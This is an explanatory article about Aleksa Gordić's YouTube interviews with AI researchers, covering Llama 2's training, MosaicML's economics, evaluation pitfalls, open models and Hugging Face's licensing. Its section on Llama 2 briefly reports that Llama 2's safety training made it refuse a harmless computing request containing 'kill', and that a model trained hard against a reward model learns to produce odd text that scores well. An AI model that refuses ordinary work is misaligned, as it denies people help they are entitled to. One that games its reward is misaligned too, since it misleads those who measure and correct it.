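# Aleksa Gordić's interviews with researchers on The AI Epiphany

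## What are The AI Epiphany interviews, and who are the guests?

The AI Epiphany is a YouTube channel on which Aleksa Gordić, a machine-learning engineer, explains research papers and programs their methods from scratch. He has also used it to interview people who build large language models and related tools. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and write text or computer code.

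Four of the interviews are reasonably well documented. The guests are Thomas Scialom, who led Meta's work on the language model Llama 2; Davis Blalock, the first employee of MosaicML, a company that sold cheaper ways to train such models; Thomas Wolf, chief science officer of Hugging Face, whose website hosts a large share of the world's downloadable models; and Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research lab Answer.AI. A fifth interview is with Tri Dao, who invented a widely used method for speeding up language models, but little beyond its title is on record.

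### Gordić and his channel

Gordić came from electrical engineering and taught himself machine learning, according to Sharma's *Forging Your AI Career with Aleksa Gordić* (2023). In the Super Data Science Podcast episode *What will humans do when machines are vastly more intelligent?* (April 2024), host Jon Krohn said that Gordić had a degree in electronics and had previously worked as a machine-learning software engineer at Microsoft and a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London.

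By July 2023, when the AI educator Louis Bouchard interviewed him, Gordić had left both companies and started Ortus, a Chrome extension that used language models to answer questions about YouTube videos. That November Sharma described Ortus as a venture in multilingual AI, and by the following April Gordić was founder and chief executive of Runa AI, a startup for building multilingual language models. He was therefore a founder himself during at least the earlier interviews, which probably explains some of his questions. Blalock's interview has a chapter on the "MosaicML moat" (whatever stops competitors from copying the company) and Wolf's has one on how Hugging Face earns money, topics an academic interviewer might have skipped.

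Gordić later founded P-1 AI with Paul Eremenko and Adam Nagel, with $23 million of seed money, to build an AI assistant for engineering teams, as Goldman (2025) reported in *What if AI could design a jet engine—or even a starship?* The status line on his GitHub profile, gordicaleksa, is still "building an engineering AGI for the built world". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work; an "engineering AGI" is presumably something narrower. The line looks like a leftover from P-1, because the same page says he "previously co-founded" the company. The newest job he lists there is tech lead at Ashish Vaswani's lab, working on the language models Rnj-1 and Rnj-1.5. The profile is undated, but it is his latest known description of his work.

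The lab is Essential AI, and Rnj-1 helps explain a few terms that come up in the interviews without explanation. The model has eight billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, more data and more computing power. But models with similar numbers of parameters can perform very differently. The Decoder's *Transformer co-creator Vaswani unveils high-performance Rnj-1 coding model* reports that Rnj-1 scored 20.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real programming problems, while a version of the Chinese model Qwen 3 of about the same size scored 4.5. Both figures come from Essential AI's own testing.

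The Decoder also calls Rnj-1 "open-source", a term the field uses loosely. Strictly, it means software, or a model together with its code and data, under a licence that lets anyone use, study and change it. "Open weights" is a weaker condition that requires only that anyone can download the trained parameters. The model card *Rnj-1-Instruct*, which lists Gordić as fourth author, puts the repository and the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. That is enough for open weights, but whether the model is open source depends on what Vaswani, Callahan and colleagues did with the training data. The term is similarly ambiguous in the title of Wolf's interview, "The Case for Open-Source AI".

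Interviews seem to be a small part of the channel. The online-course catalogue Class Central lists some of its videos, and all fifteen are paper explanations or coding lessons of under an hour. Five cover graph neural networks, which work on data made of linked points, such as road maps. Others cover the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and MuZero, or OpenAI's CLIP, which connects images with text. In one video, Gordić implements DQN, a DeepMind algorithm that learns to play video games, starting from an empty file. He also publishes implementations on GitHub. His version of graph attention networks has about 2,700 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, and his version of the original transformer, the design behind today's language models, has about 1,100. The guests were therefore talking to someone who had implemented a fair number of the field's models himself.

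### The interviews and their formats

Some of the conversations took place on the channel's server on Discord, a chat platform with voice rooms, and members of Gordić's community could listen in. Class Central's *MosaicML* labels Blalock's appearance a "Discord server talk", and Dao's has the same label.

The interviews with Wolf and Howard are more polished. Each has one guest, a sponsor, and a running time of just under an hour. Class Central's *The Case for Open-Source AI* and *Answer.ai* both show a 100-second slot near the start for Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. On his GitHub profile, Gordić also thanks Hyperstack for sponsoring 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that were scarce and expensive when these interviews came out.

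Scialom's interview is harder to classify. Class Central's *LLaMA 2 and Meta AI Projects* mentions a question-and-answer session, which suggests a live audience, but does not mention a sponsor or Discord.

| Guest | Role at the time | Earliest likely date | Length | Main chapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis Blalock | First employee of MosaicML | June 2023 | Not listed | How the company began; efficiency ("400% cheaper per year?"); its "moat"; the reasons for its growth; why evaluation is difficult |
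| Thomas Scialom | Lead of Llama 2 at Meta | July 2023 | About an hour | His career; "The Sci-Fi moment"; the value of size ("Large is all you need"); further training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning); people's preferences between answers; the future |
| Tri Dao | Author of FlashAttention-2, Together AI | July 2023 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Thomas Wolf | Chief science officer of Hugging Face | July 2023 | 54 minutes | Huggingface and the case for open-source (12 min); How does HF earn money? (2); evals, lmsys (6); TGI license? (6); Gradio, dall-e mini (2); Open Research - BigScience (8); How to get hired (3); current projects (12) |
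| Jeremy Howard | Co-founder of Answer.AI | December 2023 | 55 minutes | What is answer.ai? How to get hired? (27 min); Incentives in industry and academia (8); Mojo and Chris Lattner (4); fast.ai future? (3); unlocking human potential (10) |

The catalogue pages don't date the interviews, so the dates given here are the earliest possible ones, based on events that had already happened when each conversation took place. The data company Databricks announced its $1.3 billion purchase of MosaicML in June 2023. Class Central describes the purchase as recent, so the talk with Blalock probably followed within months. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Dao released FlashAttention-2 the same month. Howard announced Answer.AI in December 2023.

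The clue to the date of Wolf's interview is weaker. One chapter is titled "TGI license?", and TGI is the software Hugging Face uses to run language models on servers. The company replaced TGI's open-source licence with a more restrictive one in July 2023 and restored the open-source licence in April 2024. The chapter would fit best between the two changes or shortly after the second.

There is little evidence for Dao's interview. Handmade Network lists a video with the title "Flash Attention 2.0 with Tri Dao (author)!", the Discord label, and a description that opens with a link to The AI Epiphany's page on Patreon, a site for supporting creators. That is enough to treat the interview as real, but not to tell what Dao discussed beyond FlashAttention itself. FlashAttention is a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a language model weighs each piece of a text against the others,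 without changing the result. According to Latent Space's *FlashAttention 2*, Dao first published it in May 2022, and most well-known open models came to use it, including LLaMA from Meta, Scialom's employer, and MPT from MosaicML, Blalock's employer.

The table may not include every interview. Class Central covers only part of the channel, and there could be other Discord talks from the same period.

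### What the catalogue pages can and cannot support

None of these pages has a transcript, so the guests' own words are in the videos. The written material consists of chapter titles and, for every interview except Dao's, a short summary by Class Central, which lists each video as an online course with Gordić as its teacher.

Much of each Class Central summary restates the video's chapter titles in longer words. Howard's last chapter, "unlocking human potential", becomes "strategies for unlocking human potential", but the summary names no strategies. Scialom's summary invites the reader to "participate in a Q&A session", although the video is a recording. The summaries do hold a few facts that the chapter titles lack. Wolf's identifies him as the first developer of the transformers library, Hugging Face's best-known software, and lists the way the company organises its remote team as a topic,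 although no chapter has that name. The person or program that wrote the summaries evidently drew on the video or its description. Such summaries are decent evidence of which subjects came up, but very poor evidence of what the guests think about them.

Chapter titles are a more reliable guide to topics because they are part of the videos themselves, but they are not statements by the guests. Several end in a question mark, and "400% cheaper per year?" cannot be literally true, because a 100% price drop already makes something free. Blalock may have proposed that figure, corrected it or dismissed it.

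### Where the time goes

For Wolf and Howard the chapters have start times, so it is possible to work out how long each subject lasted. (The length of the final chapter in each video is accurate only to about half a minute, as Class Central rounds the total.)

One chapter, on what Answer.AI is and how to get a job there, takes up about half of Howard's 55-minute interview. The chapter times don't show how much of it goes to each subject. The chapter on how companies and universities reward research lasts just under eight minutes, although the video's full title, "Answer.ai - Addressing Industry and Academia Challenges", might lead a viewer to expect mostly a critique of those incentives. The closing chapter, on human potential, lasts about ten minutes. Between these two are short chapters on the programming language Mojo and its creator Chris Lattner, and on the future of fast.ai, the organisation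 through which Howard has taught free deep learning courses since before Answer.AI existed.

Wolf's hour is more evenly cut. It has two long chapters of about twelve minutes each, the first on Hugging Face and the argument for open source and the last on the company's current projects. Six shorter ones lie between:

- The chapter on "evals" and "lmsys" takes six minutes. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and LMSYS was the research group behind Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers.
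- The licence of TGI gets almost six and a half, more than the chapters on revenue and on hiring put together. For a single piece of server software that is a lot, and it suggests that Gordić, his audience or both cared about the change of licence.
- BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers that trained a large multilingual model, gets seven and a half.
- Gradio, a tool for putting a model's demo on a web page, shares two minutes with DALL-E mini, a small image generator that became an internet craze in 2022.

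About 26 of the interview's 54 minutes concern openness, counting the opening argument, the licence and BigScience. The title therefore describes the interview fairly, though the chapter that makes "the case" takes up less than a quarter of it.

Getting hired is the only subject that appears in both interviews' chapter titles. Wolf discusses it for two and a half minutes and Howard for an unknown part of 27 minutes, which makes sense if Answer.AI was new and looking for its first staff while Hugging Face was already an established employer. The topic also suits Gordić's audience, many of whom presumably came to the channel to learn machine learning and wanted to work in it.

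These measurements are rough. A chapter mark shows where Gordić thought a new subject began, but guests can digress, and Howard could have spent five minutes of the hiring chapter on universities. Class Central lists Scialom's and Blalock's chapters without times, so only their order is known. Scialom starts with his own career, then discusses size, fine-tuning, human preference and finally the future. Blalock starts with the sale of MosaicML, then goes back to how the company reached that point.

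## What do Scialom and Blalock say about scaling and training language models?

Scialom's employer could buy enormous amounts of computing power, while Blalock's sold ways to reduce how much was needed. Their talks with Gordić have no transcripts, so their opinions here come from other interviews. Scialom spoke at length in Super Data Science's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), recorded a few weeks after Llama 2 came out, and in Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4* the following summer. Blalock discussed similar topics in MLOps Community's *The Art and Science of Training LLMs* (2024).

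### From trading to Llama 2

Scialom was a quantitative trader when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made him want to understand the technology behind it. He told Latent Space that he took a six-month course but still knew nothing about deep learning afterwards, so he started a doctorate. He studied text generation with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores on its attempts. A company had offered him the topic, and he calls the choice "very random".

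It was a lucky one, since Llama 2 relied on the same idea. It also taught him how scoring can fail. He recalled on Super Data Science that researchers then graded generated text with formulas that counted the words it shared with a reference text, so a model could raise its score without writing any better.

At Meta, Scialom worked on Galactica, a language model for science. Meta took down the public version within days, after heavy criticism, and about two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Scialom thinks Meta oversold Galactica by advertising that it could write a paper. Meta had also presented Galactica as able to answer questions, when it could only continue text. After ChatGPT's release, Meta's leaders wanted their own ChatGPT as soon as possible. The chapter "The Sci-Fi moment" may be about this, though the title would also suit AlphaGo.

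### "Large is all you need"

This chapter title plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Scialom says he came late to the idea that size matters so much. By 2024 he was unsure whether scale was all one needed, but he told Latent Space, "I will not bet against scaling."

Making a language model larger can mean adding parameters or training it on more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers concluded that parameters mattered most. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found instead that, to make the best use of a given amount of computing power, the training text should double whenever the parameters double. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

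Meta trained Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, according to *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024). That is about 29 tokens per parameter for the largest model, which is fairly near the Chinchilla ratio, and 286 for the smallest, which made the smallest an inefficient use of computing power by Chinchilla's standard.

Scialom describes what he calls the "Chinchilla trap". The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running it afterwards. Each token costs more to generate if the model has more parameters, but not if the model was trained for longer. A company that expects millions of users should therefore train a smaller model for much longer than the rule recommends.

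Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because it scored worse on safety than the others. Scialom told Super Data Science that the team had not had time to find out whether the model or the test was at fault, and did not want to delay the other sizes by weeks to investigate.

Llama 3 kept almost the same architecture, but Meta raised the training text to 15 trillion tokens and used Llama 2 to sort good web pages from bad. The largest version, which Latent Space covered on its release in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters. Llama 4 followed in April 2025 with a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network works on each token. The year before, Scialom had said Meta had yet to explore that design properly. Llama 2 is now of historical interest, but its training method is still a good introduction to how chat models are made.

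### How Llama 2 became a chat model

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a text, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question and may well reply with more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer prompts. Annotators write prompts and good answers, and the model trains on them. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, used 27,540 such examples, a tiny number compared with the 2 trillion tokens used in pretraining. (Scialom, the paper's last author, later remembered about 10,000.) The team found that a limited set of carefully made examples worked better than a much larger set of mixed quality.

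In the next, more expensive stage, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers from the model and marked how much better it was. Meta collected more than a million of these comparisons and trained two reward models on them, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The two aims can conflict because a refusal can be safe but unhelpful.

A reward model takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and produces a number, *r(x, y)*. Training adjusts it to make this loss small:

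$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

Here *y_c* is the answer the annotator chose and *y_r* is the one they rejected. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin *m* is larger when the annotator had a strong preference.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, a gap of 0.8. With no margin, σ(0.8) is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the model had ranked the two the wrong way round with the same gap, the loss would be 1.17, so training pushes it towards the annotator's ranking. If the annotator had marked the chosen answer as much better, and the margin were 1, the loss for the correct ranking would rise to 0.80, because a gap of 0.8 is too small for such a clear preference. Widening the gap to 3 would reduce the loss to 0.13.

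The reward models let Meta improve the chat model without asking a person to judge every answer. In one method, the model generated several answers to a prompt, and the engineers trained it on the one with the highest reward. In the other, they used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO to adjust the model directly towards higher reward. They prioritised the safety score if the prompt was risky or the answer looked unsafe, and otherwise used the helpfulness score.

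PPO also included a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A reward model only approximates what people like, and a model trained hard enough against it will learn to produce strange text that scores well, much as Scialom had seen with the older formulas. For the same reason, Meta worked in rounds, collecting new comparisons on the newest model's answers. The safety training still made the model too cautious in some cases, and users complained that it mistook "kill" in a harmless computing request for a reference to violence.

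### Why choosing can teach more than writing

Scialom originally planned to rely on answers written by annotators. He had an annotation budget in the millions of dollars and meant to buy about 100,000 written answers, plus some comparisons because everybody else was using them. Written answers were the gold standard, and training a model on its own output seemed odd to him. After a few weeks, an evaluation showed that the model's answers were usually better than the annotators'. He suspected the annotators were bad, but after looking at the answers himself, he decided the model really was good.

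His explanation is that even skilled people produce uneven work, and a model that imitates them copies the whole range, including the mistakes. On Super Data Science he supposed that programmers write great code 5% of the time, so a model that imitated them perfectly would do the same. If the model writes ten independent answers, however, the chance that at least one is great is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Someone who can recognise that answer can train the model towards it, even if they could rarely have written it themselves.

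Scialom's favourite example is a haiku about language models. He says he is terrible at writing one but can say which of two he prefers. Comparing is also quicker than writing, so the same money buys more comparisons.

All this depends on judging being easier than doing, which is clearly true for poems but may not be for a long proof or a subtle program. A hurried judge can also prefer a confident wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. Scialom acknowledges part of this problem. If both of the model's programs are bad, choosing between them teaches little, and he told Latent Space that for Llama 3 Meta had annotators correct the better one by hand. He claimed superhuman ability only for some kinds of writing, and said he did not know how far it extended to reasoning or knowledge. Since then, developers have relied heavily on automatic checks for code and mathematics, such as whether a program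 passes its tests.

Scialom attributed "100%" of the improvement to preferences rather than written examples. That seems too strong, since he then explained that Llama 2 needed written examples before preference training could begin. Llama 3 needed almost no human-written examples, but only because Llama 2 could write them.

### MosaicML and the business of cheaper training

Blalock's doctorate at MIT was about making algorithms more efficient. One of his papers shows how to multiply matrices, the main arithmetic in a neural network, without multiplying. The method replaces perhaps four or eight multiplications with one table lookup, which introduces a small error.

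MosaicML suited Blalock. The company started in January 2021 under Naveen Rao, who had sold an AI chip company to Intel for $408 million. In Unusual Ventures' *MosaicML's product-market fit journey* (2023), Rao said the founders first considered replacing backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's parameters. That proved impractical, but better training methods made some jobs four, five or ten times as efficient on the same hardware. One early image-recognition job took 20 minutes instead of the usual three or four hours on a rented machine.

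MosaicML's growth was slow at first. Its first paying customer arrived in mid-2022, and after ChatGPT came out, revenue went from nothing to over $30 million in roughly six months. Gordić's talk has a chapter on the "main driver" of this growth. Rao says companies suddenly wanted language models but did not want to give an outside supplier their data or something central to their business. MosaicML let them train and keep their own models.

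Rao did not think a model could be a "moat". He said models age like cars, and the value lies in knowing how to build and customise them. On MLOps Community, Blalock said customers paid for a "complete configuration that just works", because a startup that has raised $10 million and spends $6 million on one training run can't afford a second.

Many things can go wrong in a large training run. Chips fail, sometimes by giving slightly wrong results instead of stopping. Updates to standard software break code that worked the day before. Blalock's colleague Bandish Shah guessed that there is one failure every one or two thousand GPU-hours, which means at least one an hour on a cluster of 3,000 or 4,000 GPUs. If each restart takes 30 minutes, the cluster could be idle half the time, so quick recovery is very valuable. It is hard to say how long competitors would have needed to catch up with MosaicML,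 which gave away much of its training code.

It also released models, largely as advertisements. Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity* reports that the company trained MPT-7B in 9.5 days on 440 GPUs for about $200,000, or roughly $2 per GPU-hour, and that the model matched the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA. Jonathan Frankle, MosaicML's chief scientist, called MPT-7B a demo for customers who would train their own models.

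Databricks bought MosaicML weeks later. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, had noticed the company after losing a customer to it. The price was $1.3 billion for a firm of 62 people, over 40 times the revenue Rao mentioned. But Databricks paid in its own stock, which did not yet trade publicly, and the figure included retention packages, as Fortune (2023) reported. Rao thought MosaicML might grow four- or fivefold on its own, but that selling more shares to investors would dilute his stake, leaving him about as well off as if he took the deal and Databricks only doubled in value.

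In March 2024 Blalock said he had stopped writing his newsletter because his team was using a cluster that cost more per day than he earned in a year. Days later Databricks released DBRX, a much larger model from the former MosaicML team. In MIT EECS's *Helping nonexperts build advanced generative AI models*, Frankle says DBRX proved that customers could build the best open model in the world with Databricks. Newer models have long since overtaken it, which is consistent with Rao's comparison with cars.

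### "400% cheaper per year?"

The figure in this chapter title probably goes back to a slogan from MosaicML's launch. One of the company's investors, on steve.blog (2021), called it "Mosaic's Law", under which the amount of learning a dollar buys quadruples every year. Rao was still using the number in 2025. Buntz (2025), in *Databricks VP of AI*, quotes him describing a fourfold yearly fall in cost, which is a 75% cut, as "400%".

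Rao added that this was ten times as fast as Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, which he put at 40% a year. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a 40% improvement means multiplying by 1.4 and a fourfold improvement means multiplying by 4. At 40% a year, a fourfold improvement takes a little over four years instead of one, so "four times as fast" would be fairer.

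Take a training run that costs $10 million today, and ask what the same quality of model would cost later:

| | Fourfold a year (MosaicML) | 1.4-fold a year (Moore's law) |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $2.5 million | $7.1 million |
| After 2 years | $625,000 | $5.1 million |
| After 3 years | $156,000 | $3.6 million |

The fourfold yearly saving in the slogan was close to the general trend in the field. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, better methods alone would cut costs by a factor of 2.8 a year, and the $10 million run would cost about $440,000 after three years. If chips also deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, the combined factor is about four. This makes the slogan more believable, but it also means the saving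 was less of an achievement specific to MosaicML.

Scialom's faith in size and MosaicML's in efficiency are more compatible than they look. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, a steady budget of $10 million a year will buy 64 times as much effective computing power after three years. By the Chinchilla rule, that should go into a model with eight times the parameters, trained on eight times as much text. Scialom described better algorithms as a way to get more scale. MosaicML trained MPT-7B on about seven times as much text as the Chinchilla rule suggests to make it cheap to run, the same approach Scialom would use to avoid the "Chinchilla trap".

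But the returns diminish. In typical language models, the error in predicting the next token is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so 64 times the compute reduces the error by only about a fifth. That reduction can still matter a great deal in practice, and you can't tell from the number alone which new abilities come with it.

### "Eval is hard"

Any claim that training has become four times cheaper assumes that someone can tell when two models are equally good, and a small mistake in testing can make that hard to judge. Blalock said on MLOps Community that his team got garbage when it tested the Falcon models on mathematics, because a missing space at the end of each problem changed how the software split the text into tokens. With the space added, the models worked. He said this was not unusual, and that fixing bugs in the team's tests had shifted accuracy by 10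 or 20%.

Shah recalled an opposite case, in which code had computed the wrong thing for about a year while the model scored well, and correcting it made the model worse. Blalock thinks debugging a model's accuracy is the worst debugging in computer science, because the only sign of a bug may be a number somewhat lower than it should be, whereas in most software a wrong result shows that something is broken. To learn whether one set of training data is better than another, his team might also have to spend a GPU-week on a 7-billion-parameter model, and even then the answer could be unclear.

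Even with correct code, researchers still have to decide what to test. Frankle pointed out in the MPT-7B interview that many standard tests are multiple-choice, whereas people ask models to write things. Human judges would be better, but it's impractical to have them check a model every ten minutes during training. Shah advised customers to decide how they would recognise a good model before training one, though he admitted that some can't do so until they have a model to try.

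Scialom had similar trouble at Meta. He told Latent Space that a benchmark stops being good as soon as developers aim for it, because they can no longer tell general improvement from skill at that particular test. He also wanted tests that give models credit for answering "I don't know." In his example, two models each get half of the questions right. Model A gets the other half wrong, while Model B answers "I don't know" to 40% of the questions and gets only 10% wrong. Scialom would rather have Model B.

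## What do Wolf and Howard say about open models, research and careers?

Wolf's company hosts models that anyone can download, and Howard's lab tries to make such models cheap to adapt. As with Scialom and Blalock, the views described here come from sources other than Gordić's interviews. Wolf's come from papers he co-wrote and from other interviews, and Howard's come mostly from a 2024 podcast.

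### The case for open models

Wolf was a quantum physicist and a patent lawyer before he worked on AI, according to TWIML AI's *Big Science and Embodied Learning at Hugging Face with Thomas Wolf* (2022). Hugging Face first built a chatbot in private and later switched to sharing its work, according to Metacast's *How open-source AI will reshape power dynamics in tech* (2024).

Wolf makes his clearest case for openness in two papers he wrote with many others. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) write that only rich organisations could afford to train a large language model, and most kept their models to themselves, so most researchers could neither help build these models nor examine them. One result was that most models learned mainly from English text. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) add that the people most likely to suffer from a model's faults had no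 oversight of it.

The strongest form of the argument for open models is about power. A developer decides which languages a model handles well, what it refuses to do and what counts as a good answer. Once millions of people rely on the model, those decisions affect them much as laws do, but the developer doesn't have to consult them. Users of a closed model can only ask the company to change it. If they have the weights, they can change it themselves, and if they also have the data and code, they can study why it behaves as it does. Openness also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. In a 2026 remark quoted in the CEOInterviews.AI profile *Thomas Wolf*, Wolf called the labs' transparency "really, really bad" because the public depends on what they choose to report.

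Wolf also argues, more practically, that no company can foresee everything people will build. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the “App Store” for Robots*, he describes a robotic arm that Hugging Face designed to cost $100, and says people were already trying to start businesses with it.

But downloading a model doesn't make anyone the equal of its developer. Large models need expensive chips to run, and training a successor costs far more. Companies can also stop releasing weights. Meta published Llama 2's, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, counts Meta among the "closed-source" companies. People can keep using the old weights, which become less useful as newer models appear. (Whether open release is safe is a separate question.)

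### How volunteers built BLOOM

BigScience was an attempt to act on this argument. It grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Wolf and the two organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with nearly 2,700 GPUs. They discussed how the machine could help AI research and decided to train a very large language model in the open.

More than 1,200 people registered, though Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions from only 365. The participants split into 30 working groups on subjects such as training data, model design, engineering, evaluation and law. Anyone could join several groups or start a new one. The groups' chairs held calls every two weeks, and each group tried to answer the concerns of everyone affected before deciding. Scialom contributed to the work on evaluation.

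The data groups put together 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The engineers then trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs for about three and a half months. One or two GPUs failed each week, or one for every 32,000 to 65,000 hours of GPU time. Blalock's colleague Shah guessed a much higher rate of one failure every thousand or two thousand hours. The engineers lost little time to these failures because spare machines took over automatically and they saved the model every three hours.

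BLOOM was much too large for its training text. It learned from 366 billion tokens, about two per parameter, which is a tenth of the Chinchilla rule's ratio. DeepMind published that rule while BigScience was training its models, and the team responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text. Under the rule, the best use of the same computing power would have been a model of about 57 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, but the project had only a third of that much text.

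BigScience never became a legal entity, so it couldn't pay its contributors. Hugging Face provided two program managers, one full-time and one part-time, and added staff time when a deadline approached. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help. BLOOM is therefore good evidence that hundreds of outsiders can build a large model if a government lends them a supercomputer and a company does much of the organising, but weaker evidence that volunteers could do it alone.

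Nor is BLOOM open source in the strict sense. Its Responsible AI License lets anyone download the model but forbids certain uses.

### How good are open models now?

Wolf's interview also covered public evaluations, which were producing inconsistent results at about that time. Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored open models on a fixed set of tests. In June 2023 its staff explained, in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, why the largest version of Meta's first LLaMA scored about 64% on an exam when two programs ran it and 49% when a third did. The programs worded the questions differently and used different methods to determine which answer the model had chosen.

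Chatbot Arena, the LMSYS ranking, avoids fixed questions, because visitors type their own prompts and vote without knowing which two models they are comparing. The votes give each model a rating *R*, as in chess, and the chance that people prefer model A to model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A leads by 100 points, it should win about 64% of the time. Llama 2's reward models use much the same calculation, and confident wrong answers can win votes on the Arena too. Developers can also test many versions and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the Arena before it released Llama 4.

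Sebastian Raschka estimates in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that the best open model is about three months behind the best public closed models. The leading labs also have stronger models that they haven't released.

Wolf says the gap between open and closed models shrinks or grows with each release, so he would give a range rather than one number. He expects each to end up with about half of all use, though he admits he may be biased.

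### Who pays for openness?

Hugging Face gives away most of what it makes and earns money from services such as running models on servers for customers. It wrote TGI (Text Generation Inference) to run the models. Until July 2023, TGI's Apache 2.0 licence let any company sell a competing service with the same code.

Hugging Face then released version 1.0 of TGI under its own licence. People could still read the code, change it and use it inside their companies, but anyone selling a hosted service built on TGI now needed a separate agreement. OlivierDehaene wrote in the notice of the change, *Text-Generation-Inference v1.0+ new license*, that the licence was "not a true open source license". ScanCode LicenseDB, in *Hugging Face Optimized Inference License 1.0*, classes it as "source-available", the usual term for code that anyone can read but not use freely.

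The company wanted protection from richer firms that "would just host an exact copy" of its cloud services, according to a statement quoted in Willison (2024). The license change could not apply to earlier versions. Within weeks, the hosting company DeepInfra had copied the last Apache-licensed version and promised to maintain it, as Borisov (2023) announced in *Fork of Text Generation Inference*.

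In April 2024, co-founder Julien Chaumond, posting as julien-c (2024), announced that TGI was fully open source again. The restriction had brought in no extra business by itself, and the legal uncertainty had put off outside contributors. Hugging Face now makes only small fixes to TGI, and its *Text Generation Inference* recommends other programs, including vLLM and SGLang. The nine months under the restrictive licence may have helped those rivals, but nobody has shown that they did.

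Hugging Face's reversal supports the practical argument for openness better than the moral one. The company restricted the code when it thought this would protect its income, and reopened it after the restriction failed to make money. If the restrictive licence had been profitable, the company might well have kept it.

In September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its yearly revenue of roughly $150 million, according to Estrada (2026) in *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision*. A Hugging Face employee had earlier said in Reuters Institute's *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI* that having many investors kept the company neutral. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, according to HotHardware's *It's Official*. The founders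 reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 because the investment would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder, though Delangue has not confirmed the offer.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive presents the purchase as a way to spread access to AI (Huang, 2026). He promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Wolf says the founders will stay for at least six years and that Nvidia is "amazingly aligned" with them.

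Nvidia has a selfish reason to support open models, because people who download one need hardware to run it, and Fortune (2026) notes they usually choose Nvidia's. But that gives it no reason to help rival chipmakers. Eric Hartford, who created the open model Dolphin, told Forlini that Hugging Face's transformers library is the "gatekeeper" for new models and that its new owner will have an incentive to favour its own chips. He also complained that Hugging Face had never found a way for people like him to make money from their models. If Nvidia broke its promises, developers could copy the library, as DeepInfra copied TGI, but moving three million models and 18 million users to another site would be much harder. The sale should close in the first half of 2027.

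### Answer.AI and Howard's complaint about incentives

Howard tried to deal with this kind of problem when he set up Answer.AI. He explained his thinking in Latent Space's *Answer.ai & AI Magic with Jeremy Howard*. The questions were friendly, as one of the two hosts was the lab's first investor.

Answer.AI is a small research and development lab that looks for practical uses of AI, mostly by adapting existing models rather than training new ones. Howard planned for it to have about 12 people. It has no managers or compulsory meetings, and he says he can't tell anyone what to work on.

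Answer.AI is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose besides profit. Howard gives the example of a tobacco company that offers 50% above the market price for the lab so it can use the technology to sell cigarettes to children. He thinks an ordinary company would have to accept, while Answer.AI could refuse. He exaggerates, since courts in Delaware, where Answer.AI is registered, generally let an ordinary company's board reject a takeover offer unless it has already decided to sell. Investors in the lab's second funding round also had to agree in writing to vote for long-term value, a safeguard that may matter more. Howard says people readily support that idea until a particular decision would cost them money.

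Howard's criticism of companies follows from this. Staff who own shares gain when profits rise. A chief executive who gives up profit for a principle risks losing the job, and directors fear shareholders will sue them. A company can therefore do things that nobody in charge of it likes. His main example is OpenAI in 2023, where a non-profit board was supposed to put safety first while the staff expected to get rich from their equity. He said publicly that this structure would fall apart. Two days later, the board fired Sam Altman, who was back within a week.

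Howard thinks the need for citations leads researchers to crowd into topics that are already popular and try to do "0.1% better", while promising older ideas get little attention. His example is BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a whole text at once and is good at sorting and searching documents. Chatbots use models that generate one token after another. Howard says these models have to be much larger to match the best BERT-style models at classification, and that they compete at all only because people have put far more work into them.

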